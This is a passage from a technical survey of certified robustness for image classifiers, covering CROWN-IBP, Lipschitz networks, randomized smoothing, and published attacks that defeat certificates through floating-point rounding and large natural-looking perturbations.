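This ranking reverses the usual one, since linear bounds are typically much tighter than intervals on ordinary networks. Linear bounds can be looser because the fast versions replace the two lower sides of the triangle with one line. For h₁, Wong and Kolter's line is ⅔z, which allows an output of −0.13 at z = −0.2, while an interval never allows a ReLU's output to fall below zero.

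Training with a tighter bound doesn't necessarily produce a better network either. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with an improved version of Wong and Kolter's method while raising ε from 0 to 0.3. The second-layer weights stayed about the same size until ε reached about 0.2, when they began to shrink and the share of images without a certificate began to climb. Smaller weights keep the bounds tight, but they also limit what the network can learn. With an interval-based method, the weights kept growing and certified accuracy fell much less.

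Zhang and colleagues call the success of intervals an open question, but conjecture that it comes from simplicity. Interval arithmetic on a ReLU network is equivalent to running another ReLU network of the same depth, whose input is the two ends of the allowed range. Training that network to classify correctly is a familiar problem, whereas the calculation behind a linear relaxation is more complicated and harder to optimize.

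### CROWN-IBP

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives better final networks at large perturbation budgets, but training with it is unstable because the bounds are very loose at the start. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks with IBP at ε = 8/255. The best had a certified accuracy of 25.16%, and the worst had 2.07%.

Their own method, CROWN-IBP, uses linear bounds to get through the early part of training:

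1. A forward pass computes intervals for every hidden neuron, as in IBP.
2. A backward pass starts from the leads of the correct class over the other classes, replaces each ReLU with straight lines based on those intervals, and works back to the image. This gives a linear lower bound on each lead.
3. The training loss uses a weighted average of the interval bound and the linear bound. Both are valid lower bounds, so their average is too.
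4. As ε rises, the weight on the linear bound falls from 1 to 0, and training finishes with intervals alone.

The first step saves time because the slow backward calculation then runs only for the final leads, at most ten on CIFAR-10, instead of for thousands of hidden neurons. CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP. Training the largest CIFAR-10 network with CROWN-IBP took about 25 hours on four GPUs, compared with 11 hours for IBP.

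Early in training, the linear bounds were much tighter than the intervals. By the end, the two were almost equally tight because the network had learned weights for which intervals work well. With the same settings that had produced the 2.07% network, the worst of the eight had a certified accuracy of 23.34%.

At the small budget of 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept the linear bound throughout, because linear relaxations do better there. Certified accuracy reached 53.97%, and clean accuracy was 71.52%. At 8/255 they tried three schedules for κ, the weight on the ordinary loss:

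| κ at the start and end | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 45.98% | 33.06% | 34.58% |
| 1 and 0 | 44.73% | 32.24% | 34.29% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 54.53% | 30.45% | 34.26% |

Keeping half the weight on the ordinary loss raised clean accuracy by about ten points and lowered certified accuracy by two to three points. It hardly changed accuracy under PGD. IBP with the same schedules had a certified accuracy three to four points lower.

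### Certified models under attack

The second model in that table is on RobustBench, where AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 32.64%. The 200-step PGD attack had therefore overstated its robustness by at least 1.65 points. No attack can lower the accuracy below the certified 32.24%, so it is unknown whether the model is robust on only 0.40% of the test set, or 40 of the 10,000 images.

The MNIST network mentioned earlier, with 93.32% certified and 93.96% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, is also a CROWN-IBP model. Its reported accuracy under attack was 96.38%. According to Croce and Hein, the two PGD versions in AutoAttack lowered it only to 95.32% and 94.88%, while Square Attack lowered it to 93.97%, a sign of gradient masking. Without a certificate, this would raise the suspicion that a better attack could do far more damage, but here the certificate guarantees that such an attack can succeed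 on at most 64 more images.

The IBP model that Croce and Hein tested on MNIST shows the same thing. Its robust accuracy fell from the reported 93.88% to 92.83%, still above the 91.95% that Gowal and colleagues had certified. A correct certificate doesn't depend on how well anyone has attacked the model, but rounding errors in the software can make a certificate wrong.

On MNIST, certified training produced the most robust of the nine models that Croce and Hein attacked at this budget. This CROWN-IBP model was more robust than Mądry and colleagues' model, which had 88.50% robust accuracy. The two models had about the same clean accuracy (98.38% for CROWN-IBP).

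Certificates can also help detect attacks after deployment, when the correct label is unknown. Wong and Kolter check whether any change within ε could alter the model's prediction. If none could, the input cannot be an attacked version of an image that the model would have classified correctly. The check therefore catches every successful attack within ε, but it also flags unaltered images close to the decision boundary.

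### Certified accuracy since CROWN-IBP

At ε = 8/255, the best results on CIFAR-10 now come from Lipschitz networks, which are designed to limit how fast their outputs can change as the input changes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this budget and excludes the budget from its comparison of progress in certified training for ReLU networks.

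In one such design, each neuron outputs the largest difference between its inputs and a set of learned values. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does the output, and this holds through any number of layers. An attacker can therefore lower the correct class's score by at most ε and raise another's by at most ε. An image is certified if its correct class leads by more than 2ε, without computing intervals that could widen from layer to layer.

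SortNet, a Lipschitz network from 2022, certified about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of about 55%. Training on synthetic images later added one or two points of certified accuracy. The resulting certified accuracy is about ten points higher than CROWN-IBP's, but still roughly 30 points below the 73.71% robust accuracy of the best model on RobustBench.

Loose verification explains very little of this gap, since the CROWN-IBP model's accuracy under attack is only 0.40 points higher than its certified accuracy. The certified networks are less robust than the best adversarially trained ones, and they make many more mistakes on unaltered images. The CROWN-IBP model misclassifies 55% of unaltered test images, and these errors also count against its accuracy under attack.

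The main cause is probably that certified training requires the network to classify images correctly while keeping its bounds tight at every layer, which rules out many networks that are robust but hard to certify. Larger budgets make this restriction more severe. When Zhang and colleagues doubled ε to 16/255, their best certified accuracy was 23.20%, with a clean accuracy of 33.94%. Lipschitz networks avoid loose intervals but face a similar restriction, since they cannot amplify small differences between images.

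Model size and training data also matter. The CROWN-IBP model has only five convolutional layers and was trained without extra images, whereas the 2024 leader is far larger and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' model was also trained without extra images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is only about 12 points higher than the CROWN-IBP model's certified accuracy, though its clean accuracy is 42 points higher.

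Certified training has been slow to scale up. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer network, like other recent work. Exact verification takes a lot of computation even at that scale, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) ran it on a cluster with four Nvidia H100 GPUs in each machine. Gowal and colleagues certified 6.13% of ImageNet images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, at ε = 1/255. Their network had a clean accuracy of 15.96%, compared with 51.16% after ordinary training.

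One comparison seems to favour certified training, but its PGD-trained baseline is weak. Gowal and colleagues trained their largest CIFAR-10 network once with IBP and once with PGD, then attacked both versions with 200 steps of PGD from ten starting points. The IBP version kept 34.77% accuracy and the PGD-trained version kept 24.05%. Even Mądry and colleagues' simple network kept 43.7% under a 20-step attack. Gowal and colleagues also limit their claim to the network sizes they tried.

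## Randomized smoothing

Certified training has been limited to small networks because its bounds have to be computed through every layer. Randomized smoothing doesn't need access to the layers. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. The most common label becomes the prediction. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the image would alter the prediction.

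PixelDP was the first smoothing defense with a proof. Its guarantee came from differential privacy, a theory of how much a random computation can reveal about its input, and was valid but much looser than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise.

### The theorem

Let f be the base classifier, which can be any function from images to classes. The smoothed classifier g is

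g(x) = the class c that maximizes P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here η is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each colour value. Let A be the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of x, let p_A be the probability that f returns A, and let p_B be the probability that it returns the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

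The theorem says that g returns A for every image at an ℓ2 distance from x of less than

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. A perturbation of that size could change 1,000 colour values by about nine levels each. A closer vote, with p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, gives a radius of 0.64.

The theorem assumes nothing about f beyond the probabilities p_A and p_B. It still holds if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B, which matters because nobody can compute the exact values for a neural network.

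### Why it holds and why it is tight

The two-class case contains the main idea. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud by δ, but the old and new clouds still overlap. Since f could be any function, the proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier that returns A with probability p_A on the original cloud and as rarely as possible on the shifted one.

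The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies this classifier. It should return the wrong class at the points that the shift has made relatively most likely. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, those are the points furthest along the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, which reduces the problem to one dimension. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre of the original cloud, and the attack moves the centre ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations towards it. After the attack, the probability of A is at least

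Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

In the example, an attack of length 0.5 moves the centre by one standard deviation, so A still gets at least 91% of the vote. A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so this bound equals the radius in the theorem.

The bound is tight because, for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B has a smoothed version that gives a different answer. Knowing only those two probabilities therefore isn't enough to certify a larger radius. If f is linear, R is exactly the distance to its decision boundary. A neural network's boundary is usually curved, so the true safe distance may be larger.

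Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a shorter proof. They showed that if p(x) is the probability of a class under noise, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) can change by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ when the image changes by δ. Smoothing thus limits how quickly any classifier's output can change with its input, much as Lipschitz networks do through the design of their layers.

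### Certifying an image by sampling

In practice, Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A from a large number of noisy copies:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate for A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. Use the count to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, which is correct with probability at least 1 − α. They set α to 0.001.
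4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because reusing the sample that selected the class would bias the estimate of its probability upward. Step 4 assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up, which can only make the radius smaller.

The certificate for a given image has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on Lipschitz networks, argues that even this risk is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would require many more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated. With 100,000 noisy copies that all get the same class, lowering the allowed failure rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

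A finite sample does cap the radius, however. Suppose that all n copies get class A. This could still happen with probability α if p_A were only α^(1/n), so no higher lower bound is justified. With α = 0.001, the caps are:

| Noisy copies | Highest lower bound on p_A | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

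Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million noisy copies of the input, even if the classifier gave the same answer on every copy. The practical way to certify larger radii is therefore to add more noise.

Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer copies. A separate procedure classifies perhaps 100 copies and abstains unless the leading class is significantly ahead. On clean ImageNet photographs, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied. The theorem guarantees that g's answer stays the same within the radius, but the procedure can still abstain.

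### Noise without a theorem

Random resizing and padding, ME-Net and several other broken defenses also relied on randomness, and they failed once attackers averaged over it properly. Better averaging can't defeat a smoothing certificate, because the theorem already allows for an attacker who knows the exact probabilities at every point and has unlimited computation. Whatever change this attacker chooses, the overlap between the noisy versions of the original and attacked images limits how far the vote can move. With resizing, each pattern turns the original and the attacked image into two different images, so the two sets of resized images may not overlap at all. A network can therefore classify every resized version of the original correctly and still get every resized version of the attacked image wrong.

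The theorem sets randomized smoothing apart from earlier defenses that used similar voting. Cohen and colleagues cite two earlier papers that proposed such defenses without proving any guarantee. The theorem gives a guaranteed radius for each image, though its proof assumes exact arithmetic and computers round their numbers.

### Results on ImageNet

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificates are useful only if the classifier can recognize noisy images. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of about 64 levels out of 256 in each colour value. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 97, nearly 200 times a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base network on noisy images.

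On 500 ImageNet test images, randomized smoothing gave a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. Within that small radius, an attacker can change one colour value by 127 levels or 1,000 values by four levels each. Certified accuracy fell to 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0.

Salman and colleagues raised the 49% to 56% with the same architecture by adding adversarial training. They found that ordinary adversarial training of the base network was not enough, because the certificate depends on the vote over noisy copies. They attacked the vote itself, searching for an image x′ that maximizes

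−log( average over η of F(x′ + η)ᵧ )

where F(x′ + η)ᵧ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the logarithms instead, and their attack was ineffective. A small example suggests why. Suppose that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another. Lowering the 0.01 to 0.0001 hardly changes the average probability, and the loss above rises only from 0.79 to 0.80. The average of the two separate losses nearly doubles, from 2.36 to 4.66. An attacker who maximizes that average can spend the budget on copies that are already misclassified.

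During training, Salman and colleagues estimated the gradient from at most eight noisy copies of each image. Unlike with thermometer encoding, a weak training attack could lower certified accuracy but couldn't produce a false claim of robustness, because the certificates come from the sampling procedure run after training. On CIFAR-10, their training method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58%, and pretraining with extra images raised it to 62%.

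The largest gain came from removing the noise before classification. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a publicly available diffusion model and image classifier without training either. Diffusion models learn to remove noise of many strengths, so the method adds noise to the image, gives the diffusion model the noise strength as input, and classifies the denoised image. The denoiser and classifier together act as the base classifier f, so the theorem applies unchanged. On 1,000 ImageNet images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, 14 points above the previous best. The classifier had also been pretrained on a larger dataset that most earlier methods had not used.

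A diffusion model normally removes noise over many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues got better results from a single step. The full process produces sharper images by inventing details, some of which belong to another class. A single step can also invent such details when the noise is strong. At radius 3.0, their method had a certified accuracy of 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for an earlier method without a denoiser.

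Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to tolerate these errors. If the diffusion model estimates the noise wrongly, the cleaned image differs from the original by σ times the error. They used a procedure like PGD to search for noise that made the resulting image hardest to classify, then fine-tuned the classifier on such images. Certified accuracy was 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0, compared with 68% and 59% in the same test for a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images with ordinary random noise. But the test used only 100 images, so the margin of error is about nine points either way, and 74% is not clearly better than the 71.1% from 2022.

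*Certified PEFTSmoothing* (Fu and Wang, 2024) replaces the denoiser with a small set of added weights trained on noisy images. It reports ImageNet results comparable to those of diffusion denoisers.

### The price of more noise

Carlini and colleagues tested three noise levels with the same denoiser and classifier. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image, which determines the caps in the last column:

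| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 1.60 |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 3.20 |

The classifier alone has a clean accuracy of 88.6%. Smoothing lowers this by about six points with the least noise and by almost 29 points with the most.

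Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tried to soften this trade-off in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* by choosing σ separately for each image. Letting σ vary freely with the image would break the theorem, because an attacker could change the noise level by changing the image. They proved that the certificate still holds if σ is constant within the certified radius, and formalized the proof in Lean, a proof checker. A second smoothed classifier chooses σ and certifies that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add up.

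On ImageNet, the method certified 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0 but nothing at 2.0, where a fixed σ of 1.0 certified 24.0%. One model can now cover the whole range, but some fixed noise level still does better at each of these radii. Sun and colleagues report gains of 8.6% to 17.1%, which are relative improvements over an earlier method that also varied the noise.

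### The cost of computation

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single GPU. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying the 50,000 images of the standard ImageNet test at that speed would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Diffusion denoisers add to the computing time. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, Carlini and colleagues' system processed 825 noisy copies per second on a newer GPU, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes.

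Park and colleagues replace the sampling with a second network that predicts p_A from the clean image in one pass. They set a fixed safety margin by comparing its predictions with sampled values on a separate set of images, then subtract that margin from every later prediction. Certified accuracy comes within 0.84 points of ordinary sampling. However, the guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the margin, which an attacker's images do not. The second network might also be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

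*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) allows for attacked images, but its guarantee holds only on average. A quick test approves or rejects each image, and the method limits how often the test approves an image whose prediction an attack has changed. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, with that limit set at 5%, the test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. The number of passes through the network fell from 2,000 to 51, including 50 to choose the label. The limit covers all future images together, so errors could still be concentrated in one class or on the images that matter most to an attacker.

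*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) avoids most of the sampling by using a linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise. It reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. These figures are probably not comparable, because the smoothing theorem requires a valid lower bound on p_A for the real network, and a linear approximation doesn't provide one unless its error is also bounded.

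### Limits for ℓ∞ attacks

Gaussian smoothing certifies predictions within an ℓ2 ball around the input, while an ℓ∞ budget allows any change within a cube. For an image with d colour values, the corners of the cube are √d times as far from the centre as its faces. A certified ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d.

This works well for small budgets on small images. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so a radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Carlini and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model certifies 65.5% at that radius, compared with 53.97% for CROWN-IBP at 2/255, although their classifier was much larger and had extra training data. A budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues certify 25% at a radius of 1.75, compared with 33% for CROWN-IBP and about 40% for SortNet at 8/255.

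On ImageNet, √d is about 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers only a third of a level per colour value, less than the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store.

Other kinds of noise can't do much better than Gaussian noise. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues considered any noise that guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of size ε for every base classifier. They proved that its standard deviation must be at least about ε√d for 99% of colour values, apart from a factor that depends on how far the top class leads. For ImageNet at 8/255, ε√d is about 12 times the range from black to white, so the noise would obscure the picture. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each colour value, and found that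 Gaussian noise already scales with d about as well as any other.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proved a related limit for any smoothing method that uses only the labels the base classifier gives under noise. A method that also used information about the network's internals might exceed this limit, but it would no longer work on classifiers of every design.

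## How certificates have been defeated

The theorems behind interval bounds and randomized smoothing are correct, but attackers have found ways past certificates. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. An attacker can also make a larger change than the certificate covers. In many applications, small changes measured in an ℓp norm (such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞) may not be the main danger.

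### A backdoor hidden by rounding

Computers usually store a network's values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so between 2⁵⁴ and 2⁵⁵ it can represent only every fourth whole number. Let ω = 2⁵⁴ and calculate ω + 1 − ω from left to right:

1. ω + 1 lies between two representable numbers, ω and ω + 4. The computer rounds it to the nearer one, ω.
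2. ω − ω = 0.

The correct answer is 1, and the computer does get 1 if it subtracts first and adds the 1 last.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network in which one neuron receives a very large number ω and its negative −ω from two other neurons and adds 1. The network adds the 1 last, so the neuron outputs 1. They tested the network with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which should either prove that an input is safe or find an adversarial example. MIPVerify passes the problem to a general-purpose solver, which may add the numbers in another order and get 0 because of rounding. The verifier then treats the neuron as permanently off. This happened with all three solvers they tried, at every setting.

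They used this neuron as a hidden switch in an MNIST classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained to withstand ε = 0.1. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch makes the network output the next digit up. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so an attacker can always trigger the switch within the budget. MIPVerify reported errors on 4.38% of test images, the same as for the original network, when the correct figure was 100%.

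A weight as large as ω is easy to spot, but Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights, each about 6.5 in the 20-layer version. The disguised networks still fooled the verifier almost every time.

Zombori and colleagues' defense is to change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size. Test accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the two huge weights no longer cancelled. In about half of such networks, this disables the backdoor. In one where the backdoor still worked, the verifier detected it on 98.3% of test images. They expect other rounding attacks to get past this defense.

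### Rounding attacks on ordinary networks

An attacker who controls only the input can also exploit rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked small networks trained with PGD and checked with MIPVerify. They darkened a certified image until the verifier could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the allowed change that brought the network closest to a mistake. This left the correct class with a lead so small that rounding errors could reverse it, so they tried tiny random changes until the network misclassified the image.

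They tried this attack on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five standard ways of computing the network's convolutional layers, and it succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded on 32 of the 64 images with a fast method that has larger rounding errors, and on eight with the most resistant method. A certificate that is valid for a network on one computer can therefore be false for the same network on another.

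This attack failed against CROWN, the linear relaxation used in certified training, because CROWN's bounds are looser. CROWN certified none of the darkened MNIST images. To defeat it, Jia and Rinard had to build a special network, as Zombori and colleagues did.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unmodified test images. For a linear classifier, whose certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary, they moved each image that far towards the boundary, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. In one case, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, but a change of length 333.6087764918924 altered the label.

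Across 45 linear digit classifiers, the attack succeeded on up to 23.24% of images. When Jin and colleagues replaced the computed length of each change to an image with a guaranteed upper bound on that length, the highest success rate fell to 0.16%. Many of the original successes may therefore have depended on rounding errors in the computed length.

They also attacked an ordinarily trained MNIST network. They found adversarial examples for 9,671 images, then used a complete verifier to check whether each image was safe at the distance of its adversarial example. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of the images (15.83%). They measured these distances only with ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

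Jin and colleagues' results on randomized smoothing are less convincing. They report success on up to 21.11% of certified images, but Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce this. Jin and colleagues tried 1,000 candidates per image and counted any that changed the majority vote over a limited number of noisy copies. With so many attempts, some can succeed by chance. The 21.11% came from votes over 100 copies. With 10,000 copies at the same noise level, the figure was 4.79%, which suggests that sampling error caused much of the higher figure.

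### False smoothing certificates

Voráček and Hein found a way to produce false smoothing certificates. The smoothing theorem relies on the overlap between noisy copies of an image and noisy copies of its attacked version, and rounding can remove much of that overlap.

They illustrate this with an 8-bit number format, in which numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.25 apart and numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.125 apart. If the original value is 6.5, adding noise of −4.5 gives 2, and adding −4.25, the next available noise value, gives 2.25. No available noise value gives 2.125, so a classifier that receives 2.125 can rule out 6.5 as the original.

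Their example classifier checks whether (x − a) + a equals x, where a = 210/255. The two are always equal in exact arithmetic, but on a computer they were equal for practically all noisy copies of a and only 46% of noisy copies of 0. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified a radius of 1.26 around a, although 0 is only 0.82 away and gets the other label.

Each of an image's thousands of values can reveal something about the original. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, yet each of those images had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company that knew the test images in advance could use such a classifier to pass a safety test. Voráček and Hein found no comparable problem in the ordinary classifiers they checked.

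### Sound arithmetic and its cost

Jin and colleagues showed that certificates cannot be repaired by subtracting a fixed safety margin from every certified radius, because rounding errors grow with the size of the inputs and the number of operations. In an extreme linear example, with inputs in the billions, the error in the radius reached about 1,000.

They propose rounded interval arithmetic instead. It replaces each number with an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the exact value stays inside. The certifier then reports the lower end of the interval for the radius. On random linear classifiers, this reduced their attack's success rate from about 50% to zero. They did not test the repair on neural networks.

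Rounding in either the certifier or the network can invalidate a certificate. One program for certifying Lipschitz networks rounded tiny weights so badly that it calculated a sensitivity of zero and certified every output against any change to the input. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) avoids this error by using exact fractions. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also accounts for rounding in the network, by bounding how far the computed outputs can differ from the exact ones at every input within ε.

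Such a bound depends on the algorithms and hardware used to run the network. Jia and Rinard warn that switching to a faster convolution method or lower-precision hardware could invalidate the certificate. They suggest restricting weights and internal values to coarse steps, so that rounding to the nearest step removes all numerical error. However, researchers know less about training and verifying robust networks of this kind.

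For smoothing, Voráček and Hein round each noisy image to whole colour levels before classifying it. Rounding after adding the noise would still leave errors from the software that generates the noise. They therefore calculate the probability of each rounded value to high precision and draw the values directly, using random whole numbers. The extra time per image depends on whether the same noise can serve for every image:

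| Dataset and noisy copies | Standard smoothing | Sound, noise reused | Sound, new noise each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Reusing the noise keeps each certificate valid, but it makes errors on different images more likely to occur together. The repair hardly affects accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0% with sound smoothing and 60.2% without, a difference of one image in 500.

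### Strong certificates for attacked images

Even with perfect arithmetic, an attacked image can receive a valid certificate. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, made changes far larger than the certified radius that still looked natural. Their Shadow Attack looks for a change δ that minimizes

L(x + δ, ȳ) + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂TV(δ) + λ₃D(δ)

Here ȳ is a wrong class. In attacks on smoothing, L is the average loss for that class over 400 noisy copies of the image, so a low value means nearly all the copies get the same wrong label. The other terms make the change hard to notice. C penalizes large average shifts in colour, TV penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalizes changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The weights λ balance these aims. The result is usually a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas.

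Against smoothed classifiers, the attack worked on every image for which the classifier had not abstained. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger certified radii on average than the natural ones:

| Dataset | σ | Average radius, natural images | Average radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
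| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On ImageNet, the attacked images' radii were clearly smaller than those of natural images at the two higher noise levels, although Ghiasi and colleagues describe them as larger on average. To save computation, they tried only ten of the thousand classes as targets there, so a fuller search might have found stronger certificates.

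They also attacked CROWN-IBP models, using the interval bounds from training as the loss. At ε = 8/255, about 33% of attacked images were certified with a wrong label, while about 28% of natural images were certified with the correct one. At ε = 2/255, the paper's text gives the attack's success rate as roughly 15%, but the results table implies 46% to 50%.

All of this is consistent with the theorems. A certificate with radius 0.65 guarantees that every image within 0.65 of the submitted one gets the same label, but not that the label is correct. An original photograph within that distance would get the same wrong label, so if the model classifies the original correctly, the attacker must have moved the image by at least 0.65.

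This matters to anyone who uses certificates to decide which inputs to trust. Suppose a company automatically accepts images with a certified radius above 0.5 and sends the rest to a person. With the CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.5, this rule would probably accept a larger share of Shadow Attack images than of genuine ones. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the underlying problem "detection without distinction" and warn that users may expect more security from a "guaranteed" defense than it provides.

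Certificates can help an attacker, because a radius shows how much an image must be altered before its label can change. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

### The dispute over ℓp certificates

The case against ℓp certificates is that real attackers rarely have to stay close to a particular image. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past a filter can crop it, add a border or take another photograph. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports no real situation, after a search for one, in which an attacker would need a change that people could not notice. It concludes that defenses against such changes would lack a strong security motivation even if an ℓp norm measured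 human perception perfectly. The Shadow Attack strengthens this argument by showing that even an attacker who wants a natural-looking image can leave the certified region.

Certified models also make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. One CROWN-IBP model has 45.98% clean accuracy and 33.06% certified accuracy at 8/255, while an ordinary network might have 95.2% clean accuracy but misclassify every attacked image. If all mistakes are equally bad, the certified model is guaranteed to do better only when attackers alter more than about 60% of inputs.

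*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) replies that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement in security-critical uses. An attacker who can crop or repaint a picture can usually make small changes too, so a model that fails against them is not safe. Certification also ends the cycle of new defenses and new attacks, at least for changes within the budget. The paper adds that accuracy, robustness and certifiability may not fundamentally conflict.

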